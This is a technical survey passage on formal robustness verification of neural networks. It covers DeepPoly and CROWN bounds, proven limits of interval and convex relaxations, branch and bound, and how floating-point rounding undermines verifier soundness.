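| x₃ = x₁ + x₂ | exact | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₄ = x₁ − x₂ | exact | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₅ = ReLU(x₃) | 0 and 0.5x₃ + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₆ = ReLU(x₄) | 0 and 0.5x₄ + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₇ = x₅ + x₆ | exact | [0, 3] | [0, 4] |
| x₈ = x₅ − x₆ | exact | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x₉ = ReLU(x₇) | exact | [0, 3] | [0, 4] |
| x₁₀ = ReLU(x₈) | 0 and 0.5x₈ + 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
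| x₁₁ = x₉ + x₁₀ + 1 | exact | [1, 5.5] | [1, 7] |
| x₁₂ = x₁₀ | exact | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x₁₁ − x₁₂ | exact | [1, 4] | [−1, 7] |

x₇ is the first variable to get a tighter bound than the box analysis gives. Substituting the upper bounds of x₅ and x₆ gives 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ + 2, and substituting for x₃ and x₄ gives x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The box analysis adds the upper bounds of x₅ and x₆, which are both 2, and gets 4.

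The property follows from the last row. The separate bounds on x₁₁ and x₁₂, [1, 5.5] and [0, 2], overlap and imply only that the difference is at least −1. DeepPoly therefore treats the difference as one more affine variable. Back-substitution turns x₁₁ − x₁₂ into (x₉ + x₁₀ + 1) − x₁₀, which is x₉ + 1, and gives the bounds [1, 4]. The lower bound is positive, so the property holds. The true range is [1, 3]. Boxes give [−1, 7], which is too loose to prove the property.

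Singh and colleagues also used DeepPoly to produce what they believe was the first proof of robustness to rotations that interpolate between pixels. They ran an interval analysis on the rotation program to bound each pixel's value over a range of angles, then verified the network on the resulting box. The boxes for wide ranges were too loose, so they split the range into small parts and verified each separately. Together, the boxes cover every rotated image, as the first of AI2's three inclusions requires.

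### CROWN: the same bounds without γ

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) had already presented nearly the same method without using abstract interpretation. Its algorithm, CROWN, requires two linear functions that bound each neuron's activation function from below and above on [l, u]. Theorem 3.2 then gives two linear functions of the network's input that bound each output throughout the input region. The proof uses back-substitution, working from the last layer to the first and choosing the lower or upper line according to the sign of each coefficient.

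CROWN's final step uses a closed formula to find the extreme values of a linear function on the input region. If the region is the ball of all inputs within Euclidean distance ε of an image c, the maximum of a linear function with coefficients w is its value at c plus ε times the Euclidean norm of w. CROWN can therefore use the ball directly, even though there is no smallest polyhedron that contains it.

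*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) lists DeepZ with three independently developed methods that bound an unstable ReLU with the same lines. One of these is Fast-Lin, whose upper and lower lines have equal slopes. CROWN can choose a different lower slope, which let Zhang and colleagues certify a perturbation per pixel 21% larger than with Fast-Lin on an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, and 26% larger on a CIFAR-10 network with seven.

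*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) calls DeepPoly "mathematically identical" to CROWN. For ReLU networks this is true except when u = −l. The two triangles then have equal areas, and the published rules break the tie differently, with DeepPoly using the lower bound 0 and CROWN using x.

The twelve-variable network has ties at x₃ and x₄. With CROWN's choice, the lower bound of x₇ becomes x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. The ReLU at x₉ is then unstable, with inputs in [−2, 3], and CROWN again uses its input, x₇, as the lower bound. The difference x₁₁ − x₁₂ = x₉ + 1 is therefore bounded below only by 2x₁ + 1, whose minimum is −1, so the proof fails. Both rules are sound, but whether each proves the property on this network depends on how it breaks ties.

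### Sound but not monotone

Because DeepPoly switches between two lower lines, its abstract transformer for ReLU is not monotone. Widening the input bounds can exclude points that the narrower bounds allowed. With input bounds [−1, 0.9], the lower bound is y ≥ 0, since 0.9 is less than 1, and the point (0.5, 0.1) is allowed. With [−1, 1.1], the lower bound becomes y ≥ x, which excludes that point. DeepZ's transformer is not monotone either, since it allows (0.5, 0.25) for the bounds [−1, 1] but not for [−1, 3].

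The excluded point is not an output of the network, because ReLU(0.5) = 0.5. Soundness requires each abstract result to contain the true outputs for the same abstract input, and Lemma 4.1 guarantees that both triangles contain the graph of the ReLU. Soundness does not require one abstract result to contain another, and composing layers does not require f# to be monotone.

Monotonicity matters more in the analysis of programs with loops, where the solver has to find a fixpoint. In *Enforcing Termination of Interprocedural Analysis*, Schulze Frielinghaus, Seidl and Vogler (2016), like the Cousots, do not assume monotonicity for soundness. They give the equation "y is 1 if y = 0, and 0 otherwise", which has no solution, so an analysis that keeps re-evaluating it alternates between 0 and 1 forever. They design solvers that stop on such systems and still give sound results. Analysing a feedforward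 network takes only one pass, so it does not have this termination problem.

A network verifier can prove a property on one interval but fail to prove it on a smaller interval contained in the first. For example, suppose a network computes y − x, where y = ReLU(x), so its output is never negative. (A layered network can carry x past the ReLU as ReLU(x + 2) − 2, which DeepPoly handles exactly on the intervals used here.) For x in [−1, 1.1], the verifier uses the lower bound y ≥ x, which proves that the output is at least 0. For x in [−1, 0.9], it uses y ≥ 0, which shows only that the output is at least −0.9, so it returns "unknown" even though the first proof covers this interval too. *Improving Strategies via SMT Solving* (2011) describes the same effect in program analyses that use widening, where a stronger assumption about the inputs can produce a weaker conclusion.

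This also affects searches for the largest provable perturbation. CROWN uses binary search, raising ε after a successful proof and lowering it after a failure. If success at one ε does not imply success at every smaller one, the search may miss the largest value that CROWN could prove. The value it returns is still valid, because CROWN found a proof at that ε.

Keeping the lower line fixed would make the ReLU rule monotone in its input interval. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) analyses both fixed versions as DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1. Each version uses the larger of the two possible triangles at some neurons.

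The switch also causes trouble in training. Some methods train a network by adjusting its weights in small steps to improve its provable bounds. With CROWN or DeepPoly, a tiny change in a weight can flip a lower line and make the bounds jump. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network with several kinds of bounds. Training with boxes gave provable robustness on 86.8% of images, compared with 70.2% for CROWN, whose bounds are much tighter. They attribute only part of the difference to these jumps, since DeepZ has no such jumps and did no better, at 69.8%.

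### Sigmoid, tanh and max pooling

The proof for the logistic function σ, also called the sigmoid, follows the same plan with calculus in place of Lemma 4.1. The slope of σ increases up to x = 0 and decreases afterwards, so on any interval [l, u] the smallest slope occurs at an endpoint. Call it λ′. Starting from the left endpoint, σ rises at least as fast as a line of slope λ′, and therefore

σ(x) ≥ σ(l) + λ′(x − l).

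Working backwards from the right endpoint gives the upper bound σ(x) ≤ σ(u) − λ′(u − x). DeepZ uses these two parallel lines. On [−1, 1], λ′ is about 0.197 and the band between the lines is about 0.069 high, whereas the interval from σ(−1) to σ(1) has width 0.462.

DeepPoly's bounds on the sigmoid are tighter when the input interval lies on one side of zero. For positive x the curve bends downwards, so the straight line between its endpoints lies below it and gives a tighter lower bound. For negative x the curve bends upwards, so the line gives a tighter upper bound instead. The proofs also work for tanh, which has the same S shape.

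The published proof that this rule preserves the invariant has a gap. It has to show that every point in γ(a) satisfies σ(l) ≤ y ≤ σ(u), but it assumes y = σ(x). γ(a) contains every point between the two lines, and most of these are not on the curve. The theorem is still true. Neither line slopes downwards, so for x ≥ l the lower line is at least σ(l), and for x ≤ u the upper line is at most σ(u). Any y between the lines is therefore between σ(l) and σ(u).

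For the sigmoid, CROWN uses different lines from DeepPoly when l < 0 < u, so the two are equivalent only for ReLU. CROWN's upper line starts at the left endpoint of the curve and touches the curve at some point d ≥ 0, which binary search can find. An implementation has to round d down, because if d is slightly too large, the line is too flat and cuts through the curve, which makes the bound false.

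For max pooling, DeepPoly checks whether one input's numeric lower bound exceeds the numeric upper bounds of all the others. If so, that input is the maximum, and the rule is exact. Otherwise, the rule uses the input with the largest numeric lower bound as the output's lower bound, and the largest numeric upper bound as the output's constant upper bound. Both are sound because a maximum is at least as large as each input and no larger than the largest upper bound.

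*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the tool that won the 2026 verification competition, extends the recipe to other functions, giving linear bounds for sine and for the product of two variables. A product has two valid lower bounds and two valid upper bounds, and any weighted average of either pair is also valid. Once the bounds for an operation are proved, back-substitution can use them without change. All these proofs assume exact real arithmetic, though the DeepZ and DeepPoly papers also give versions that allow for rounding.

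### Abstracting the network itself

DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN represent sets of values that pass through a fixed network. In *Abstract Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020) instead represent a set of networks by merging neurons into a smaller network whose weights are sets of numbers. A verifier can then analyse the smaller network in place of the original.

Their running example has the two hidden neurons of the absolute-value network, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), and three outputs, h₁ + h₂, h₁ and h₂. They merge h₁ and h₂ into one neuron h. The incoming weights were 1 and −1, so the weight into h can be anything in [−1, 1]. The outgoing weights double because h stands for two neurons. The weight to the first output is 2, and the weights to the other two can each be anything in [0, 2].

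The concretisation of this abstract network is the set of all ordinary networks with weights in these intervals. The abstract network is sound if, for every input, at least one of these networks gives the same output as the original. The matching network may differ between inputs. For x = 1, the original outputs are (1, 1, 0). An incoming weight of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 2, 2 and 0 give h = 0.5 and the same three outputs.

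In this example h equals the average of h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, and the general proof works in the same way. Sotoudeh and Thakur show, layer by layer, that some permitted choice of weights makes each merged neuron equal to the average of the neurons it replaces. They need two conditions on the activation function:

- Its outputs are never negative. The proof divides the outgoing connections among the merged neurons in proportion to their values, and negative values would give invalid proportions.
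- For any list of inputs, some number between the smallest and the largest has an output equal to the average of their outputs. Every continuous function satisfies this.

ReLU and the logistic function meet both conditions. Leaky ReLU, a common variant that multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, violates the first. With a constant of 0.5 and x = 1, the hidden values are 1 and −0.5 and the outputs are (0.5, 1, −0.5). Every output of the merged network is h times a non-negative weight, so the outputs cannot have opposite signs. No choice of these weights can therefore reproduce the original outputs, and the abstraction is unsound.

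A threshold function that returns x for x ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise violates the second condition. For x = 1 the first output should be 1, but h can only be 0 or 1, so 2h is 0 or 2.

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that for any activation function that has both positive and negative outputs, or that violates the second condition, some network and some merging give an unsound result, provided that the weight sets are at least as precise as intervals. An earlier method by Pavithra Prabhakar and a colleague covered only ReLU and intervals. If a function has negative outputs, one can repair the problem on a bounded input region by adding a constant to each activation to make it non-negative and cancelling the effect in the next layer. This adds at most one neuron per layer.

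The framework also allows polyhedra as sets of weights, although its definition requires a Galois connection, which polyhedra lack in general because some sets have no best abstraction, that is, no smallest enclosing polyhedron. This causes no problem here because every merged weight matrix is a weighted average of finitely many basic ones. The convex hull of the set of merged matrices therefore has finitely many corners and is the smallest polyhedron containing the set.

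Merging reduces precision even for a single input. At x = 1 the merged network's first output can be anything from 0 to 2, while the original gives exactly 1. The merged network is smaller to analyse, but Sotoudeh and Thakur left measuring how much verification time their generalised method saves to later work.

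## 2019 to 2025: true properties that a sound analysis cannot prove

A transformer that always returns ⊤, which describes every possible value, is sound for any function, but a verifier built on it would prove nothing useful. How often a sound verifier succeeds depends on its precision, and since 2019 researchers have proved several limits on how precise particular kinds of analysis can be.

### How losses build up

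Boxes lose precision on the absolute-value network because they do not record that both hidden neurons depend on x. In a deep network, such losses can multiply. For example, a layer that maps (x, y) to ((x + y)/√2, (x − y)/√2) gives back (x, y) when applied twice, so a stack of 20 such layers leaves its input unchanged. A box analysis treats the two coordinates as independent at every layer, which widens the bounds by a factor of √2 each time. For x and y in [−1, 1], zonotopes give [−1, 1] for each output after 20 layers, but boxes give [−1024, 1024], even though each transformer is the best possible one for boxes.

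The result also depends on how a network computes its function. For example, ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) both compute the function that is 1 for x ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. For x in [−1, 1], interval analysis gives [−1, 2] for the first formula and the exact range [0, 1] for the second. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) uses the same function to make this point. So perhaps every function has some network that interval analysis handles exactly.

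### Three points on a line

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that this is false in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. They consider classifiers whose output must be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the strongest possible requirement is that the sign stays correct when a point moves by any distance ε below 1. The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which computes 1 − |x|, meets this requirement. But for x in [−ε, ε], interval analysis gives the output range [1 − 2ε, 1], so it can prove that the output is positive only when ε is below 1/2.

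Other networks do better, but no feedforward ReLU network of any size lets interval analysis prove the right sign at all three points for every ε below 1. The proof uses the theorem that if a ReLU network gives the same output v at two inputs p < q, then the computed bounds include v for some interval [a, b] with p < a ≤ b < q. A network that classifies the three points as required is positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity its output is 0 at both −1 and 1. The computed bounds for some interval strictly between −1 and 1 therefore include 0, so the analysis cannot prove that the output is positive there.

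The same theorem rules out exact interval analysis of |x|. Any network that computes |x| outputs 1 at both −1 and 1, so the computed bounds for some smaller interval include 1, even though |x| never reaches 1 there.

The limit is stricter for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the points are again 2 apart and the outputs alternate between 1 and −1. Mirman and colleagues show that interval analysis cannot prove any of these networks correct within distance α of every point if there are at least ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which is nine when α = 0.5. Yet for any number of points, some such network classifies them all correctly at every distance below 1.

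### Nearly exact networks exist

Baader and colleagues had already proved a positive result. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and let δ be any positive number. Then there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in the region,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B, and n# is the interval analysis of n. The computed bounds are therefore within δ of the true ones.

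This is compatible with the result about three points. Applying the theorem to 1 − |x| with δ = 0.005 gives a network that interval analysis can prove correct for every ε up to 0.99, but no single network allows such a proof for every ε below 1.

The construction cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. For each slice, a small network outputs a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how far f has risen through the slice. The network's last step clips its output, so the bounds from interval analysis stay within [0, 1], and each slice adds an error of at most δ/2. Slices well below l or well above u add none. At most two slices contribute to the error at each end of the range, so the error there is at most δ. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020), Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues extended the theorem to other common activation functions, including the logistic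 function and tanh.

The theorem is of little use for a network f that has already been trained. Since n differs from f by at most δ, bounds on n, widened by δ, would also hold for f. But building n requires knowing on which boxes of a fine grid f stays above a given value. That is itself a verification problem, and the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Wang and colleagues proved that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient general method can build n. They consider networks with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1, and the problem of finding both ends of the output range to within δ. This is trivial if δ is at least 1/2, because 1/2 is then an acceptable answer for both ends, but it is NP-hard for any smaller δ. One pass of interval analysis through n would solve the problem, so an efficient method for building n would solve an NP-hard problem efficiently.

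One can instead train a network from the start for interval analysis. The best result Baader and colleagues cited in 2019 was a CIFAR-10 network with 49.49% accuracy and provable robustness on 32.04% of images, for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, while ordinary networks exceeded 95% accuracy. The theorem implies that if an accurate and robust classifier exists, some network matches it and can be proved robust with intervals. Failure to find one is then due to the network's size or the training method.

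### The convex relaxation barrier

More precise domains have limits too. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied every method that encloses the graph of each activation function in a convex set, one neuron at a time. For an unstable ReLU y = ReLU(x) with x in [l, u], the smallest such set is the triangle

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

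DeepPoly and CROWN keep only one of the two lower bounds. If a verifier keeps all three inequalities for every neuron, finding the smallest possible output becomes a linear program, which standard solvers can solve exactly. No method in the family can give a better bound than this program. Salman and colleagues also proved the same limit for a second group of methods, which work on the dual of the original optimisation problem and do not relax the activation functions. Their proof covers ReLU, logistic and tanh layers, and max pooling with blocks that do not overlap.

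To find out whether the limit matters in practice, they solved these linear programs for every neuron of several networks on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives results for three MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either as given or after some change of up to ε to each pixel. An attack gives a lower bound on this error, and a verifier gives an upper bound. An exact solver was limited to one hour per image, so it left some undecided.

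| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | Full triangles | Fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To be provable by relaxation | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the second row, the exact solver proved robustness for 65.63% of the images and the full triangles for only 38.41%. So for at least 27% of the images, the network is robust but no method in the family can prove it. The full triangles need much more computation than the fast relaxation and gained about ten percentage points over it. On the third network, which Salman and colleagues trained with a relaxation in mind, the triangles came within three percentage points of the exact answer, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the network.

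### Relaxing neurons together

The triangle relaxation loses precision on the formula max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y). For x and y in [0, 1], the difference x − y is in [−1, 1], so the relaxation gives ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2. The resulting upper bound on max(x, y) is (x + y + 1)/2, which is 3/2 at x = y = 1, where the true value is 1.

Rewriting the network cannot remove this error. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* proves that no finite ReLU network for max(x, y) gives exact bounds on every box under the triangle relaxation. A finite network has finitely many boundaries at which a ReLU switches, so around some point with x = y, the only switching happens on the line x = y. In that neighbourhood, the formula y + ReLU(x − y) is at least as precise as the whole network, and it is not exact. With only one input, every convex function made of finitely many straight pieces,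 including |x|, has a finite ReLU network that gives exact bounds under the triangle relaxation.

An analysis can get past this limit by relaxing ReLU(x − y) as a function of x and y together, instead of as a function of their difference. Since x and y are both at most 1, ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y on the whole square, and adding y to both sides gives the exact bound of 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops relaxations of this kind, which still treat one neuron at a time. In experiments, a fast verifier based on them outperformed the strongest possible method that uses triangles.

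Other verifiers relax groups of neurons jointly. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, asked whether relaxing whole layers in the best possible way would be enough to prove every true property. They answer no, with an example that one can check by hand. The inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and the first layer computes

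u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The possible pairs (u₁, u₂) form the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), with two spikes that extend along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The output is at least 1 at all of these points. But any convex set that contains both tips also contains their midpoint (1, 1), where the output is 0. An analysis that passes a single convex set from the first layer to the rest therefore cannot prove any lower bound above 0.

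Mao and colleagues prove that for every input region with flat sides, some network makes the error as large as one likes. Relaxing several consecutive layers together does not help, even if the group spans a fixed fraction of the depth, such as 90%, because one can insert layers that copy their input between the two parts of the network until no group contains layers from both parts. Relaxing all the layers at once would be exact, but computing that relaxation is as hard as the original verification problem.

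They also show how to rewrite any network so that relaxing whole layers gives exact bounds on a given region. The new network clips its output to the true output range, so building it requires knowing that range in advance. Clipping would make even interval analysis exact on that region. This does not contradict the impossibility proof for max(x, y), which concerns exactness on every box at once.

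### Splitting the problem

The limits above apply to a single pass over the whole input region. A verifier can also cover X with smaller regions X₁, …, Xₖ and analyse each one separately. If they leave no gaps, then

f(X) ⊆ f(X₁) ∪ … ∪ f(Xₖ),

so the union of the computed sets contains every output. The verifier stays sound as long as its analysis of each piece is sound.

On the absolute-value network, splitting [−1, 1] at 0 makes boxes exact. For x in [−1, 0], ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is in [0, 1], so their sum is in [0, 1]. The other half gives the same range, whereas a single pass gave [0, 2]. For the classifier 1 − |x|, intervals give [1 − ε, 1] on each half of [−ε, ε], which proves that the output is positive for every ε below 1. Without splitting, no network allows intervals to prove this for every such ε.

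Splitting the inputs is impractical for images, since halving the range of each of 784 pixels gives 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. Many verifiers instead split on unstable neurons, whose ReLU input z may have either sign, a method known as branch and bound. The verifier analyses the cases z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 separately, and the ReLU is linear in each. Once every ReLU input has a fixed sign, the network is affine on that piece, and a linear program finds its exact bounds. With k unstable neurons there are at most 2ᵏ pieces, so the process always ends and the verifier is complete. Boxes would not be enough for the final step, because they lose precision even on affine expressions such as x − x.

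Often the verifier can stop much earlier. In the example with two spikes, splitting on the two neurons of the first layer gives four cases, in which the possible pairs (u₁, u₂) form the triangle, two line segments along the axes, and the origin. Each of these sets is convex, and linear programs with the triangle relaxation prove that the output is at least 1 in every case. For the two segments, this works even though some later neurons are still unstable.

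The number of pieces depends on the precision of the relaxation. Mao and colleagues compare the worst-case number of pieces for two branch-and-bound procedures, one that relaxes each layer as a whole and one that relaxes single neurons. Relaxing whole layers never requires more pieces, and on one family of networks it requires exponentially fewer than DeepPoly. But each piece takes much longer to analyse, so the proof may not be faster.

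### Tighter relaxations in 2026

Researchers have recently tried to gain precision without losing speed. Much of this work uses semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices that can express relations between pairs of neurons. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that semidefinite methods need too much computation for networks with more than 10,000 neurons, while methods such as CROWN scale to millions.

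Their own method is for input regions that contain every image within a given Euclidean distance of the original. Boxes fit such a ball badly, because in 784 dimensions the corners of the smallest enclosing box are 28 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. An earlier semidefinite method used ellipsoids aligned with the coordinate axes, but an affine layer usually tilts them, and a new aligned ellipsoid around a tilted one can be far too large. Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape. To save time, they replace the matrix condition with a stricter one that is easier to check. This can only rule out some valid bounds, so the method remains sound. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, verified accuracy rose by between 17% and 57.5% over earlier methods, and by between 27% and 63.5% when they added branch and bound.

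Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, use a still tighter semidefinite relaxation, which matched the exact answer in 95% of cases in a test on 100 ReLU networks. Solving it directly takes too long on larger networks, so they replace it with a smaller, non-convex problem. A solver for that problem may stop at a local minimum, which is lowest only among nearby points. If the true minimum of the relaxation is lower, the solver's value cannot be relied on as a lower bound on the network's output, and a verifier that used it could report a false property as proved. Their program therefore tries to certify that the minimum is global, and only a certified value can support a proof.

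## 2018 to 2026: rounding errors and deployed networks

A soundness proof applies only to the function f it was written for, which is why Cousot's subtraction table for signs fails for 32-bit integers. Proofs about neural networks usually take f to be the network in exact real arithmetic, but computers round after almost every addition and multiplication. A verifier can therefore prove that the exact network's outputs stay inside C even though the deployed network produces an output outside it.

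### Why the order of addition matters

Many networks run in single precision, which represents each number with 24 significant binary digits and a power of two. Between 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and 2²⁵, the only numbers it can represent are even integers. When an exact result falls between two representable numbers, the usual rule picks the nearer one or, in a tie, the one whose last significant digit is 0. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 is midway between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, so it rounds to 2²⁴.

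Suppose a neuron adds 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴. The exact sum is 1. In single precision, (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 also gives 1, but (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0 because the first addition rounds to 2²⁴.

A file of trained weights does not specify the order of additions. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five ways the PyTorch software library can compute a convolutional layer, two on ordinary processors and three on graphics processors (GPUs). The rounding errors already differed after the first layer. One of the five, the Winograd algorithm, uses a different formula, which runs faster but has larger errors. So the same weights give slightly different functions depending on the hardware and software.

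Szász and colleagues introduced two terms for guarantees a verifier might offer. Theoretical soundness means that the verifier's bounds contain the network's exact real-number output, even though the verifier computes in floating point. Practical soundness means that the bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce, even if the order of operations changes between runs.

Soundness for real arithmetic does not imply soundness for floating-point arithmetic, or vice versa. An interval analysis that follows the order (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 returns [1, 1], which contains the exact sum but not the 0 that a machine gets by computing (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ in single precision. An analysis that copies that machine's arithmetic returns [0, 0], which contains the machine's result but not the exact sum.

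### Rounding inside the verifier

Outward rounding is the standard way to achieve theoretical soundness. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If x ≥ l₁ and y ≥ l₂, then x + y ≥ l₁ + l₂, and rounding l₁ + l₂ down never increases it, so the result is still a lower bound. For (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ in single precision, the addition gives [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2] and the subtraction gives [0, 2], which has width 2 because the rounded bounds do not record what the rounding removed.

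Domains that store linear bounds need more than this, because the coefficients are also calculated. For x in [−1, 2], the upper line in DeepPoly's ReLU rule has slope 2/3, which cannot be represented exactly in binary floating point. Singh and colleagues adopted a technique that Antoine Miné published in 2004 for ordinary programs. They replace each coefficient with a small interval that contains the exact value, and do all arithmetic on these intervals with outward rounding.

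This complicates back-substitution, which depends on the sign of each coefficient. When a coefficient interval has no definite sign, as with [−10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁹], DeepPoly drops the linear bound and uses the variable's numeric bounds l and u, which is safe for either sign. In the sigmoid rule, limited precision can make the computed upper line cross the curve before reaching its right end, which Singh and colleagues say happens often when the perturbation is small. Their program detects such cases and uses the constant bounds σ(l) and σ(u) instead, rounded outward.

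Many other verifiers ignore rounding. Singh and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that Reluplex and Fast-Lin were unsound for this reason. Jia and Rinard then showed how to find the resulting errors systematically. They studied MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns each question into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables record which branch each ReLU takes. A commercial solver handles the program in double precision but does not track its rounding errors.

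Jia and Rinard darkened test images until MIPVerify only just reported them as robust, then searched the permitted region around each for an image that PyTorch classified differently. They tested 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on all five implementations and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases, including half of the 64 Winograd cases. Because the search needs images that MIPVerify only just reports as robust, these figures do not estimate how often it is wrong about ordinary images. The counterexamples do prove that MIPVerify can wrongly report robustness for a network that nobody has tampered with.

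It was harder to get a false proof from CROWN. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and for none of the darkened ones, so its loose bounds happened to prevent false proofs there. But when Jia and Rinard chose the weights themselves, they obtained a false proof from CROWN too, and confirmed it on all five implementations.

A safety margin has the same limitation. One might verify robustness to perturbations of up to 0.1 and claim it only up to 0.09999, but Jia and Rinard object that nothing guarantees that rounding errors are smaller than the difference. Someone who controls the weights can scale up the network's scores, which scales up the errors too.

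In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built networks to fool a complete verifier. Murray (2026) recounts in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that the verifier reported these networks as robust, although certain trigger inputs changed their behaviour. This matters to anyone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier.

Outward rounding has also been slow to come to GPUs, which fast verifiers depend on. In their July 2026 workshop paper, *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot explain that the verifier PyRAT rounds outward on CPUs. Its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which does not let users control the rounding direction, so that version lacks the guarantee that outward rounding provides. Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, does interval arithmetic with outward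 rounding on a GPU and splits the region into smaller boxes when the bounds are too loose. It stops working on a box once the box is narrower than 10⁻⁶.

Tsao and Talbot also report unsound results from several leading verifiers that ignore rounding. But JET itself treats every neuron as a real number and every layer as an exact equation. Its concretisation is a set of real numbers, so it guarantees only theoretical soundness.

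### Rounding in the deployed network

Szász and colleagues argue that even handling rounding perfectly inside the verifier does not solve the second problem. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness for interval analysis and its variants, the methods now used to guarantee theoretical soundness.

The neuron with three terms shows why. Suppose C requires an output of at least 0.5. A verifier that evaluates (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 with outward rounding gets [1, 1], because every step is exact, and reports the property as proved. The deployed network computes (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ and returns 0. Greater precision in the verifier would not help, because its answer is already exact for the real-number function.

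Intervals do become practically sound if the verifier follows the deployed order. Write down(z) and up(z) for the floating-point numbers just below and just above z, or z itself if it is one of them. Every standard rounding rule returns a number rnd(z) with

down(z) ≤ rnd(z) ≤ up(z).

Suppose the machine's values x̂ and ŷ lie in [l₁, u₁] and [l₂, u₂]. Then l₁ + l₂ ≤ x̂ + ŷ ≤ u₁ + u₂, and rounding preserves order, so

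down(l₁ + l₂) ≤ rnd(x̂ + ŷ) ≤ up(u₁ + u₂).

The same argument works for multiplication and ReLU, so by induction the interval at every step contains the machine's value. It also contains the real-number value, as before. In the example, the deployed order gives [0, 2], which contains both 0 and 1.

Soundness also depends on the precision of the analysis and the network. An analysis that rounds outward in single precision covers a network that runs in double precision with the same order of operations, because every single-precision number is also a double-precision number. But an analysis in double precision may not cover a network that runs in single precision. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 is exact in double precision, so the analysis returns [1, 1] for (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴, while the same calculation in single precision returns 0.

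For zonotopes, following the order and precision is not sufficient. Consider this sequence of operations for an input x in [−1, 1]:

h₁ = x + 2²⁴

h₂ = h₁ − 2²⁴

y = h₂ − x.

In real arithmetic y is always 0. A zonotope analysis writes x = ε and obtains h₁ = 2²⁴ + ε, then h₂ = ε, then y = 0. It stores the centre and the coefficient of ε separately, and single precision represents each exactly, so outward rounding again changes nothing. But when the network runs in single precision on x = 1, it computes h₁ = 2²⁴ and h₂ = 0, and returns y = −1.

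Interval analysis in the same order gives [2²⁴ − 1, 2²⁴ + 2] for h₁, [−1, 2] for h₂ and [−2, 3] for y, which contains the machine's answer. The zonotope analysis records that h₂ and x are equal and cancels them, but they are equal only in real arithmetic, without the machine's rounding.

A zonotope analysis can recover practical soundness by adding a new noise symbol for every rounding in the network. The rounding error in h₁ is at most 1, so h₁ can be represented as 2²⁴ + ε + ε₁, with ε₁ in [−1, 1]. Then y equals ε₁ plus a much smaller term for the last subtraction, and the range of y includes −1. Linear bounds need similar extra terms because back-substitution cancels x in the same way.

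Szász and colleagues tested their argument on eight verifiers, using networks they built to behave differently depending on the order or precision of floating-point operations. None of the verifiers was sound in every test.

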